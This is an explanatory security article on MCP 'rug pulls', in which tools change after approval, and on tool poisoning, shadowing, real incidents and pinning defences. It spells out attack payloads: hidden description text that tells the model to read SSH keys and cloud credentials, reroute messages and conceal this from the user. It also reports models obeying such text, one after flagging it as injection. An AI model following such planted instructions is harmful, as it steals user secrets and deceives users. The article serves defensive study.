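# The MCP "rug pull": when a tool's definition changes after the user has approved it

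## How MCP tools are approved and how they can change afterwards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is an open standard for connecting applications built on large language models to outside data and software. An assistant might use MCP to search a company's tickets or send a WhatsApp message. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard. Third parties write much of the software that assistants reach through MCP, and users commonly approve it once, when they connect it. In a rug pull, the supplier later changes a tool in a harmful way, and the old approval carries over to the changed tool.

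### From listing to call

The Model Context Protocol overview distinguishes between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A client is the component inside the host that communicates with a server. The server, which may be a program on the user's machine or a remote service, provides tools, which are functions the model can choose to run. Many security writers use "client" to mean the whole application, so their advice for clients applies mostly to the makers of hosts.

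A client sends a `tools/list` request to a server to get the definitions of the tools it offers. Each definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page on tools, gives the example of `get_weather`. Its description is that it gets current weather information for a location, and its schema requires one argument, a city name or zip code. The host puts this text into the model's context, the material the model reads before it replies. When the user asks about New York, the model picks the tool and the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument "New York". The server runs the function and returns the temperature as text, which the client passes to the model.

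That call carries the tool's name, the arguments and some general data about the client and the protocol version, but nothing that refers to the wording of the definition. If the server has rewritten the definition of `get_weather` since the user approved the tool, the call looks the same as before.

### What an approval covers

According to the Model Context Protocol overview, hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before authorising it, but MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. The page on tools recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, using "SHOULD", the standards term for a recommendation, instead of "MUST", the term for a requirement. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, advised developers to treat the SHOULDs as MUSTs.

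An approval usually applies to a server or to a tool's name. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes the typical arrangement, in which the host asks for approval once, when the user first connects the server, based on the tool's description at that time. With a local server, the user may be approving a startup command rather than a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a host that offers one-click installation to show the exact command that will start the server. That command identifies a program but doesn't show which tools the program will list or how their descriptions may later change.

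Hosts can also ask the user to approve individual calls, but an instruction in a tool's description can steer the model even if the user never approves a call to that tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) pointed out that a server can put text into the model's context before the model has called any of the server's tools.

The user may not have seen that instruction either, because many hosts show only the tool's name or a shortened description, while the model receives the full one.

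### Tool poisoning

The security company Invariant Labs built an attack that uses malicious instructions in a tool's description that the model can read but the user cannot see. Its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for such instructions.

Its example is a tool named "add", which takes two numbers to add and a piece of text called "sidenote". The tool's description starts harmlessly, but text inside a tag marked as important then instructs the model to read two files on the user's machine and pass their contents as the sidenote. One is Cursor's MCP configuration file, which often holds credentials for other servers. The other is a private SSH key, which can give access to the user's accounts on remote machines. The description also instructs the model to explain the mathematics of addition to the user and not to mention the files.

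When Invariant Labs tried the tool in Cursor, the agent read the files and sent them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid the SSH key even in the extended view. Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack in only one host, with a server it had prepared, and reported no success rate. The result shows that the attack could work in the spring of 2025, but not how often it would work on a current model.

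If an attacker poisons a tool from the start, the malicious instruction is already there when the user or an administrator reviews the tool, and anyone who opens the full description can find it. An attacker who adds the instruction after the review avoids detection at that stage.

### The rug pull

"Rug pull" was already slang, best known from cryptocurrency projects whose founders disappear with the investors' money. Invariant Labs applied the term to MCP in its notification of 1 April, using the heading "MCP Rug Pulls" to describe a server that changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. The company compared this to a known problem with the Python Package Index, a public library of software, where attackers upload a package and later add harmful code to it. Days later, Elena Cross used the heading "Rug Pull: Silent Redefinition" in an essay on MCP security. Her example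 is a tool that looks safe on day 1 and has diverted the user's API keys to an attacker by day 7. Willison quoted her in his post of 9 April 2025, which spread the term.

The same post describes a demonstration that Invariant Labs had just published. In it, the user has connected two servers to one host. One, whatsapp-mcp, gives the model access to the user's WhatsApp account, with tools that search contacts, list messages and send messages. An attacker controls the other, which offers a tool called `get_fact_of_the_day`. The tool's definition is harmless when the user approves it.

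Later the attacker's server replaces the description of the fact-of-the-day tool but keeps its name. The new description contains instructions for sending WhatsApp messages. Whenever the model sends one, it must replace the recipient with a particular phone number, supposedly a proxy that will forward the message. It must also attach the results of any earlier listing of the user's chats, supposedly so that the proxy can verify the user's identity. According to the description, messages will otherwise fail, and the user does not need to know. When the user next asks the model to message a friend, it uses the genuine WhatsApp tool to send the chat history to the attacker.

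This can happen even if the model never calls the fact-of-the-day tool, because the tool's description alone changes how the model uses a tool from another server. This technique is known as tool shadowing. Invariant Labs observed that when an attacker combines shadowing with a rug pull, the log that the user sees may show only trusted tools.

The one remaining safeguard was the confirmation prompt shown before the message was sent. To hide the stolen data from the user, the attackers' instructions required a long run of spaces between it and the real message. Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default, so the dialog showed "Hi!" and left the rest off-screen. The false phone number stayed visible, and a user who checked it could have stopped the theft.

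Willison saw no convincing general remedy for malicious instructions in text that a model reads. He thought rug pulls were easier to address, because a host can show the user a tool's original description and alert them if it changes. According to the Invariant Labs text he quoted, hosts that initially showed users the description did not, at the time, notify them of later changes.

### How a definition can change

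A local server often comes as a package from a public registry. If the start command names the package without fixing a version, a later launch can fetch a newer release with different tool definitions, even though the command the user approved has not changed. This tends to leave evidence, because anyone can compare the two releases. A malicious local server has less need to manipulate the model. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats it as a program that can already execute arbitrary code on the user's machine, and such a program could read an SSH key directly.

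The operator of a remote server can change its software at any time, without changing anything on the user's machine or publishing a release that others could inspect. An attacker who operates such a server has no program running on the user's machine and has to reach local files through the model, so the tool's description matters more to the attacker than it would with a local server.

A definition can also change without any update. A server can contain both a clean definition and a poisoned one from the start, and return the clean one for the first `tools/list` request and the poisoned one for a later request. Inspecting the first response would not reveal the poisoned definition.

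Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested a mid-session change to a tool's description in July 2026. The test server, built on the official Python SDK, offered a tool called `list_dir`, described in two short sentences as listing the files in a directory and returning only their names. When the tool was listed again in the same session, its name and schema were identical, but its description now included an instruction to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials and pass them to another tool. No protocol message signalled the change, and the protocol did not require a new approval. The result was the same on three server libraries, although two of them belong to the same official SDK.

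Rashidi's client only took measurements and had no language model attached. The experiment therefore shows what MCP permits, but not whether Cursor or Claude Desktop would have detected the change. A simple keyword filter flagged the poisoned text, which was in plain English, and a person could have read it if the host had shown the tool's definition again.

A server can also announce a change through a notification called `list_changed`. It indicates that the list of tools has changed but not how, and the client then requests the list again. Rashidi stresses that the notification only marks the client's stored list as out of date and does not prompt the user to approve the tools again. An attacker could even use it to get a new description into the model's context promptly.

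### The specification of 28 July 2026

Rashidi's test used the protocol as it stood before a large revision dated 28 July 2026. That revision is still the current version, since Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next for 30 March 2027. The July revision removed sessions, so each request is now self-contained, and several of its changes affect how clients learn about tools.

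One rule is that lists no longer vary from one connection to another, according to the official Model Context Protocol summary of the revision. The protocol's page on tools also forbids a server to vary its set of tools as a side effect of other requests on the connection. Read strictly, this bars a server from changing its list because the client has already requested it once. But the set may still change over time, and a client that receives two different lists cannot tell a planned switch from an ordinary update. A malicious server would also have little reason to comply.

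Servers must now also attach two fields to every list of tools. `cacheScope` indicates whether intermediaries may share a stored copy between users. `ttlMs` sets how long, in milliseconds, a client may treat the list as fresh. The specification's example uses 300,000, or five minutes. Once that time has passed, the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it. The client in the official Python SDK stores lists this way by default, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

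Unlike a pin, this cache lifetime doesn't hold a tool's definition fixed until the user accepts a new one. The server chooses the lifetime and can set it to zero. When it expires, the client takes whatever the server sends, and doesn't have to compare it with the earlier text or show it to the user. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) also calls the lifetime a hint rather than a guarantee, and allows the server to change its tools before the lifetime expires. A `list_changed` notification makes the stored copy stale immediately.

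*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed the fields to save clients unnecessary requests and make them less dependent on connections that stay open for notifications, not to improve security. Its short security note considers a malicious server that sets too long a lifetime, so that clients keep old data, and rates the risk as minimal. In a rug pull, keeping old data protects the user by delaying the attacker's new description, so an attacker would set a short lifetime.

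Clients now have to request change notifications by type. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server must not send any type of notification the client has not requested, so a client that omits `toolsListChanged` from its request is not notified when tools change. Even when a client does request these notifications, the specification only recommends that the server send them. This keeps clients up to date when servers cooperate, but it relies on each server to report its own changes.

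### Whether the host must ask again

None of these documents requires a host to ask for the user's consent again when a tool's definition changes. The closest rule, in the overview, is that hosts must obtain consent before invoking any tool. If a host showed the full current description before every call, the user could notice a change in the tool being called. But the rule does not specify how long consent lasts or whether it still applies after the definition changes. Even a user who approved every call would have no control over descriptions already in the model's context.

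The official Model Context Protocol security guidance has no entry for tools that change after approval. It mentions `list_changed` once, in a passage on how stolen session identifiers could leave a user with tools they did not know were enabled. The remedies in that passage concern session handling.

The maintainers know about the gap. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, adopted on 13 June 2026, sets the scope of the group that reviews threats to the protocol. That scope includes changes to approved tools and whether they should count as versioning, grounds for re-approval or security events. The charter's agenda lists the meaning of `list_changed` after approval as "Open" and names nobody to lead the work.

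## Which changes count as a rug pull

Writers on MCP security agree that a rug pull happens after the user approves a tool, but they disagree about which changes count. Some count only changes to the text that the model reads, while others also count changes to the code and machines behind the tool. This matters in practice because a host can detect only some of these changes.

### A narrow and a broad definition

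Invariant Labs used the term narrowly, for a change to a tool's description. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal to add signed tool definitions to MCP, uses it broadly, for any malicious change that a provider makes to a tool's functions, data access or permissions after the user has approved the tool.

Their example is a tool called "Daily Wallpaper". The user approves version 1.0, which asks for permission to use the internet and change the desktop wallpaper. Weeks later the provider, or someone who has broken into the server, alters the code so that the tool also searches the user's Documents folder for files with financial keywords and uploads them. The version label stays at 1.0, so the host does not ask again. (The example only works if the server has access to the user's files, as a local program would.)

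If a server changes a tool's code but not its description, the change is not a rug pull on the narrow definition, which covers only changes to the description. The host receives any new description and could compare it with the old one, but it has nothing to compare when only the code changes.

Later writers tend to use the term broadly. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, has a single entry for rug pulls that covers swapped descriptions, backdoors behind an unchanged interface, compromised dependencies and endpoints that move to an attacker's server. If a dependency is compromised, the tool's provider may be a victim too. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) goes further and includes cases where a provider removes a function that others depend on.

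Both the narrow and broad definitions require malice, which software cannot detect. A host can detect only that something has changed, so someone then has to judge whether the change is harmful.

### Timing and payload

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's definition. It counts as a rug pull only if the instructions are added after the user approves the tool. Invariant Labs' "add" tool was already poisoned when the user approved it, so it was not a rug pull. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the tool was poisoned after approval, so it was both. A rug pull can also happen without poisoning, as in "Daily Wallpaper", where no hidden text instructs the model to do anything.

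A malicious server may not need to change after approval. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that pose as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launch malware on Windows as soon as they start, before the agent's first tool call. Re-approval after a change would not help against these servers.

Papers on the subject do not use terms consistently. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" for impersonation, which the title of their paper calls "tool squatting". In their example, an attacker copies the name, description and schema of a genuine tool, "SecureDocs Scanner", and claims the same company as its provider. The user or the model picks the copy, which sends every document it scans to the attacker. This attack requires no hidden instructions and no later change to the tool. Their defence against tool poisoning is therefore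 a defence against impostors. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* also uses "tool poisoning" for tools with misleading names.

### Shadowing

Tool shadowing, the technique behind the WhatsApp demonstration, does not require a rug pull. Invariant Labs also tested it without one by connecting Cursor to a trusted server that could send emails and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. According to the adding tool's description, all emails had to go to a particular address to prevent "proxying issues", and the application would crash if the model put the real recipient in the recipient field. Cursor's agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had specified someone else. In the log, only the arguments of the email call showed this.

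The attack works because the host puts the definitions from all connected servers into the same context, where the model reads the false rule before it chooses any tool.

If a rug pull delivers the false rule after approval, the next suspicious action is a call to the trusted email tool. A host that requests confirmation only for unfamiliar tools would not request it for this call.

### How often models obey

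A poisoned description does harm only if the model follows it. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran an early large test of this with 45 real MCP servers and 20 model configurations. For each of 1,348 test cases, they added a poisoned tool to a server's genuine tools and gave the model an ordinary request. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the malicious action, so their figures are directly relevant to shadowing.

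The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective kind changed an argument in a call that the user's request already required, as in the email experiment. Models rarely refused, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues found that an effective tool description specifies when to act, what to do and a plausible reason for doing it. When they moved bare commands from an older benchmark's tool results into tool descriptions, the commands almost never worked on the model they tried.

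The models in that study are now old. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026, running each through up to 12 software frameworks for building agents. They planted a secret file, connected a malicious server alongside a legitimate one, and tried 45 attack scenarios. The overall success rate was 22.9%, but the models differed enormously:

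| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The overall rate is not directly comparable with the MCPTox average because Wang and colleagues counted calls that the model proposed, while Shaikh and Montaruli required evidence that the agent had made the call or contacted the attacker's server. The two studies also used different scenarios. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, newer Claude models resisted the attacks far better than older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor.

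The secret demonstrably reached the attacker's server in 12.1% of the successful attacks. That figure probably understates the danger, because in about half of the successes the agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which in this experiment recorded the call without forwarding anything.

Even the low rates should be treated with caution, because all 45 scenarios draw on published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models' training data may have included similar attacks. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the call.

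Neither study gives a success rate for rug pulls. Wang and colleagues inserted the poisoned tool from the start. Shaikh and Montaruli list rug pulls among their attack classes, but they used single-turn interactions and did not report results for that class separately. The rates in both studies are still a reasonable guide to what happens once a changed description has reached the model, since the model acts on the text it receives.

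Shaikh and Montaruli also reported the rug-pull problem to the maintainers of the MCP software kit. The maintainers rejected the report, replying that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". In a shadowing attack, though, that review helps only if someone checks the arguments of a call to a trusted tool.

### Deadbugz

In August 2026 the security company Pillar Security found a server in public circulation that changed its own definitions. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes the server, `productivity-suite`, which offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, began returning different text when the client asked for its tools or prompt templates. The new text contained instructions for the model to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, shell history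 and Kubernetes configuration, and to hide the search from the user.

The server spread through GitHub pull requests, which are proposals to change another project's files. On 10 August one account sent 23 of them to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects in 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the server's web address to a project's MCP configuration. Four pointed to a hidden Python file on the local machine, and two were submissions to directories or listings.

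When Fogel reviewed the 23 pull requests, 19 were closed, four were still open, and none had gone through GitHub's merge function. Fogel names no victim and reports no stolen credentials. The researchers triggered the malicious text themselves, with harmless requests. Someone could have connected to the live server by another route, but the known evidence shows only an attempted rug pull.

Deadbugz fits the narrow definition, although its author did not have to edit anything after approval. The public source code already contained the malicious text and the three-call trigger, so a reviewer who read it could have found both versions of the tool's definition. Bhatt and colleagues' wording, taken literally, might exclude Deadbugz because it describes the provider altering the tool after consent. But the model later received a different definition from the one the user approved, which is what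 matters to the user.

### postmark-mcp

In the best-known case of actual theft, the tool's code changed but its description didn't. Postmark is a service for sending email, and `postmark-mcp` was a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. According to Koi, the security company that exposed it, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Koi says "nothing else changes" in that release.

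This case is a rug pull only under the broad definition. The model called an email tool to send an email, and the tool did so. No instruction misled the model, and a host that compared the old and new definitions would have found them identical. Koi's monitoring software flagged the evidence in the package's code.

It was also a case of squatting. The developer had copied Postmark's official code from GitHub and released it under the same name. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm before the incident.

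ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious release to 17 September. That left users little time to develop the trust that Koi describes as built up over 15 versions and then betrayed.

The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi guessed that the package was forwarding 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, that each of those belonged to a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but installed copies would have kept forwarding mail.

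### MCPoison

The flaw known as MCPoison was in a host, Cursor. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), written for the security company Check Point, showed that Cursor tied the user's approval to the name of an entry in a configuration file. Each entry also contains the command that starts a local server, and Cursor did not check whether that command had changed.

In one demonstration, an attacker adds an MCP entry with a harmless command to a code repository shared with the victim. The victim opens the project and approves the entry. The attacker then keeps the entry's name but replaces the command with one that gives the attacker remote control of the victim's machine. Cursor runs the new command without asking each time the victim opens the project. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-54136*, the attacker needs write access to the shared repository or some way of editing files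 on the victim's machine.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Charikov and colleagues found that in this version any change to an entry, even an added space, prompts the user to approve it again.

MCPoison falls outside the narrow definition because no server sent a new tool description. It fits the broad definition only loosely. Bhatt and colleagues have in mind a provider who alters a tool, but in MCPoison a collaborator alters the user's settings, and the replacement command need not start an MCP server. As in the other cases, an old approval covered something the user had never seen. MCPoison was easier to fix than most because the host already reads the file that contains the command. The new prompt covers that file, but an unchanged command can still start a server whose tools have changed.

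### Servers that move to a new host

The remaining case is a remote server that keeps its name but moves to another address. The public MCP registry lists servers by name, along with the packages or web addresses clients use to reach them. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the whole registry in August 2026, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of these servers, 8,900 had more than one version, so each version could be compared with the next.

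Of those 8,900 servers, 40.6% had changed silently at least once, meaning that a description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. The description had changed for most of them (3,242), and the remote endpoint had moved to a different host for 370, or 4.2% of the 8,900.

Kraishan calls a server listing's move to a new host the closest observable analogue of a rug pull, but says that most of the 370 such moves were surely routine migrations. A company that changes its cloud provider leaves the same record as an attacker who takes over a server's listing. A move counts as a rug pull under the narrow definition only if the new host also sends a different tool description, and under the broad definition only if it is malicious, which cannot be determined from the registry.

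The census therefore measures the opportunity for rug pulls, not how many have occurred. It doesn't record who had approved a server before it changed. It is also unclear how many existing users a move would reach. Kraishan writes that clients look up a server's name when they install the server. A host that saved the old address would presumably keep using it.

The rewritten descriptions are the registry's summaries of whole servers. They matter less than the definitions of individual tools, which the model reads. The registry does not store tool definitions, so none of the 72,606 version records contains one. A server could replace every tool description it sends without leaving a trace in the registry.

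An endpoint can also get a new owner while its address stays the same. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found expired domains among 15,465 indexed MCP servers. Anyone who registered one of these domains could answer requests meant for the previous owner's server, and comparing registry versions would show no change of address.

Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness in their code. This is a correlation, and Kraishan favors immature development practice as the explanation. The most common serious weakness was accepting network connections without authentication, which suggests carelessness more than a planned attack.

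The same study searched the source code of 14,353 servers for tool poisoning and found no overt cases. This is good evidence that crude attacks like the published demonstrations were rare in the registry, but Kraishan's scanner looked for known patterns and would miss disguised instructions. It also checked published code at only one point in time. It might catch a server like Deadbugz, whose source contained the malicious text from the start, but it could not catch one whose operator had not yet written the text or kept it only on a remote machine.

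## Checking a tool against the definition the user approved

A host or user can guard against later changes by pinning what was approved. Version pinning keeps the server package on the user's machine at one release. Definition pinning stores a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) of each approved tool definition and checks later definitions against it. The two methods catch different changes, and Invariant Labs recommended both in its April 2025 notification.

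### Version pinning

To pin a version, the user edits the command that starts a local server. In *Pin your MCP server version*, Chi gives the usual forms: `@1.2.3` after the name of an npm package, `==1.2.3` for a Python package started with uvx, and a SHA-256 digest for a Docker image. According to Chi, most setup guides still give a command without a version.

A user who had pinned `postmark-mcp` at 1.0.15 would not have received the release that copied emails to its developer. Someone who first installed the package two days later could have pinned the malicious release. Pinning also blocks security fixes until the user changes the pinned version, and the package's dependencies may still change unless the user pins those too.

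Version pinning doesn't work for a remote server, because the user has no release to pin. It also fails against a local server that contains two definitions of the same tool and switches between them while it runs.

### Definition pinning

Definition pinning works on what the server sends, so it applies to local and remote servers alike. The host follows these steps:

1. It puts each tool's definition into a standard form, so that meaningless differences, such as the order of named fields, do not affect the result.
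2. It computes a hash of that text.
3. When the user approves the tool, it stores the hash together with the server's identity and the tool's name.
4. Each time the server lists its tools, it computes the hashes again and compares them with the stored ones.
5. If a hash differs, or a tool has no stored hash, it blocks the tool until the user approves the current definition.

The host must check each tool's definition against the approved one before the model reads the tool list. Invariant Labs advised checking the description's hash before executing a tool, but that is too late to stop tool shadowing, which works even if the malicious tool is never called.

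The hash also has to cover both the description and the input schema. Suppose a user has approved a weather tool, `get_weather`. In one attack, the server adds a sentence to the description telling the model to read an SSH key first. In another, the server leaves the description alone and adds a second argument, `context`, which the schema describes as the user's recent messages. The model reads the schema too, and may fill in the new argument.

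| Change to `get_weather` | Hash of description only | Hash of schema only | Hash of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction in the description | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |
| New `context` argument in the schema | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |

Some text that reaches the model is not part of any tool definition. Deadbugz also changed its prompt templates, which a hash of its tools would not cover. DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes a program that hashes a server's prompts and resources as well as its tools. The program keeps the hashes in a file alongside the project's code, so developers can review any change as they would a change to the code.

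The next table compares the two kinds of pinning, assuming the user pinned a harmless version or definition.

| Later change | Version pinning | Definition pinning |
|---|---|---|
| New local release with a poisoned description | Stops it | Stops it |
| New local release with harmful code and the same definition, as in `postmark-mcp` | Stops it | Misses it |
| Same local release, which switches to a poisoned description | Misses it | Stops it |
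| Remote server that sends a poisoned description, as in Deadbugz | Does not apply | Stops it |
| Remote server that changes its behaviour only | Does not apply | Misses it |

If a tool is already malicious when the user approves it, the host stores the malicious definition as the approved one and raises no alarm unless it changes. The risk is greater if the host pins the first definition it receives without asking anyone to approve it. *ADR-004* (2026) from MCP Hangar, a program for controlling MCP traffic, rejects that design as a security risk. MCP Hangar instead requires an administrator to approve each hash. Even then, an administrator who sees only a shortened description may approve text they have not read.

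### What hosts and scanners do

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) surveyed eight MCP products on 30 September 2026 to find out what happens when an approved tool's schema widens, meaning that it starts to accept values it previously rejected. Partway through a session, their test server removed a restriction that had kept its `read_file` tool inside a sandbox and added a `webhookUrl` argument, without changing the tool's name or description. The server then sent a `list_changed` notification.

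None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine asked for re-approval:

| Product | Evidence | Response to the wider schema |
|---|---|---|
| Official TypeScript SDK | Test and source code | Sends the wider call without comparing definitions |
| Official Python SDK | Test and source code | Sends the wider call |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test and source code | Accepts it silently unless the developer turns on a check |
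| VS Code | Source code | Keeps the approval, which depends on the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the list and matches its rules to tool names |
| mcp-scan | Test and source code | Gives no warning, because it hashes only the description |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Not determinable |
| Cursor | Documentation | Not determinable |

This is weaker evidence about what users experience than "none of six" suggests. Three of the six are software kits, which leave approval screens largely to the developers who build on them, and one is a scanner. Only VS Code and Claude Code are hosts, and Ameur and colleagues ran neither. The survey also tested only a wider schema, though an approval that depends on a tool's name would presumably still apply if the description changed.

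Vercel, a web-development company, added its check in version 7.0.19 of the AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, and gave rug pulls as the reason in its release note. The function `fingerprintTools` computes the hashes, and `detectToolDrift` reports which tools the server has added, removed or changed. The source code, which the security company Socket displays, sorts the named fields of each definition and computes a SHA-256 hash over the description, input schema and title. It keeps the order of lists, so a server that only reorders a list of required arguments will trigger a warning. The hash doesn't cover annotations, the hints a server uses to mark a tool as read-only or destructive.

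The developer still has to store the approved hashes and decide what to do when one changes. An application that calls `detectToolDrift` but ignores the result gives its users no protection.

Much earlier, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) had announced a scanner whose Tool Pinning feature detected changed descriptions. The announcement came ten days after the company's warning about rug pulls. Users ran mcp-scan separately from the host, so it could find a change only when someone ran it. It hashed only the description, which fit Invariant Labs' narrow definition of a rug pull but missed changes to the schema.

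According to Ameur and colleagues, version 0.4.6 removed the feature. The scanner is now called Snyk Agent Scan, and its documentation describes scans for prompt injection, tool poisoning and malware but doesn't mention pinning. These scans check whether a tool's current text looks malicious, so they can flag a tool that was malicious from the start, which pinning would accept. But they may miss a harmful change that is worded innocently.

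### Platforms that freeze definitions

Some platforms keep the approved definition in use while a new one waits for review. Unlike blocking the tool, this often lets the user keep working.

When a company connects its own MCP server to ChatGPT and an administrator approves the connection, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and inputs, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. To update the snapshot, an administrator selects Refresh, sees what has changed in existing tools, and publishes the new version. New tools are off by default. If the live server no longer matches the snapshot, calls can fail, and ChatGPT does not alert administrators that a server needs review.

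OpenAI treats the plugins in its public directory differently. *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an earlier rule that locked the names, signatures and descriptions of published tools until the developer resubmitted the app for review. In jbrodriguez's *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, another developer ran into that lock after a small edit to one description and was told that reinstalling the plugin would not help and that they needed to submit a new version.

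OpenAI now scans published servers daily, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. Its *Remote MCP server review requirements* says that a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes automated checks, and that a new tool stays unavailable until it passes. The user does not approve the change, so the protection depends on how well OpenAI's checks recognise malicious text.

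A developer must submit a new plugin to move a server to a different host, which would prevent the silent host changes that Kraishan found in the public registry. But calls still go to the live server, and OpenAI keeps a copy of the definition, not of the server's code, so a server can change its behaviour before any scan takes place.

Microsoft chose a stricter rule for the registry of MCP servers in Windows. Its *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced that these servers would not be able to change their tool definitions at runtime. Microsoft's developer documentation now requires each server to include a list of its tools that exactly matches what it returns when it runs. This rules out a switch like the one in Deadbugz, though a new release could presumably declare different tools.

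Developers can also freeze definitions in their own applications. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* presents a program that copies a server's definitions into the application's code. The company's reasons include cost and quality as well as security, because even a non-malicious server can change the text in an agent's prompt without warning.

### The proposal for digests in the protocol

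SEP-1766, a proposal to amend MCP, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest (a hash) for every tool, which hosts could then use to pin the tool. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, when MCP Hangar's developers decided to implement it anyway. MCP's index of accepted and final proposals still did not include it in late November, so the specification does not require these digests.

The host has to compute the hash itself from the text it receives. If it compared only digests sent by the server, a malicious server could send the old digest with a new definition, and the host would not detect the change. Hosts can already compute their own hashes without SEP-1766. A common standard could add agreement on how to compute the hash, so that different hosts and administrators could recognise the same definition.

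### How often honest tools change

The main objection to definition pinning is that honest developers often change their tools. If most warnings are about harmless edits, users may start approving changes without reading them, and will then approve a malicious one too.

Ameur and colleagues measured how many warnings there would be. They collected 604 releases of 39 server packages from January 2025 to September 2026, including the official reference servers and some of the most downloaded third-party ones. They ran each release, recorded its tools and compared it with the next, which gave 565 pairs of releases. They then counted how often a host would need to ask for re-approval under different rules:

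| When the host asks again | Re-approvals |
|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| A schema change that may admit new values (the SchemaCaps rule) | 645 |
| A schema change that may break old calls | 617 |

Of the 2,004 re-approvals, 807 were for changes to only a description or title. The totals cover tools present in both releases of a pair. Servers also added 907 new tools, which a host would have to ask the user to approve under any of these rules.

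Third-party servers accounted for 1,895 of the 2,004, or about eight for each new release. The official servers averaged about one for every three releases. A host could show all the changes in a release on one screen, which would interrupt the user less often but give them more to read at once.

Few people run 39 servers, so a typical user would face only some of these requests. The sample also leaves out remote servers, whose operators can change a definition without publishing a release. The study counts how often a host would ask for approval, but it had no users, so it doesn't measure how carefully people would review the requests. Ameur and colleagues think that even 645 requests over 21 months would encourage people to approve without looking.

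### Asking only when a schema admits new values

The SchemaCaps rule reduces the number of requests by checking whether a change lets the agent do something it could not do before. One example is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which could be any string and selected the program that interpreted the command.

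Every old call still worked, so a developer would consider the change backward compatible. But the agent could now choose the interpreter. A user who had allowed certain commands assuming a particular interpreter would run them could no longer rely on that restriction.

Let [S] be the set of all calls that the old schema accepts and [S′] the set that the new one accepts. A change is backward compatible if [S] ⊆ [S′], because every old call remains valid. Keeping the approval requires roughly the opposite, [S′] ⊆ [S], so that the new schema accepts nothing that the old one rejected. Adding `shell` is backward compatible but does not meet the condition for keeping the approval.

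The full rule also covers default values. If a server changed the default for `shell` from Bash to PowerShell, the schema would still accept the same calls, but a call that omitted the argument would run in a different interpreter. The host therefore requests approval again, as it does when the software cannot determine whether the new schema is wider. If the schema only becomes narrower, for example because an optional argument becomes required, the approval carries over.

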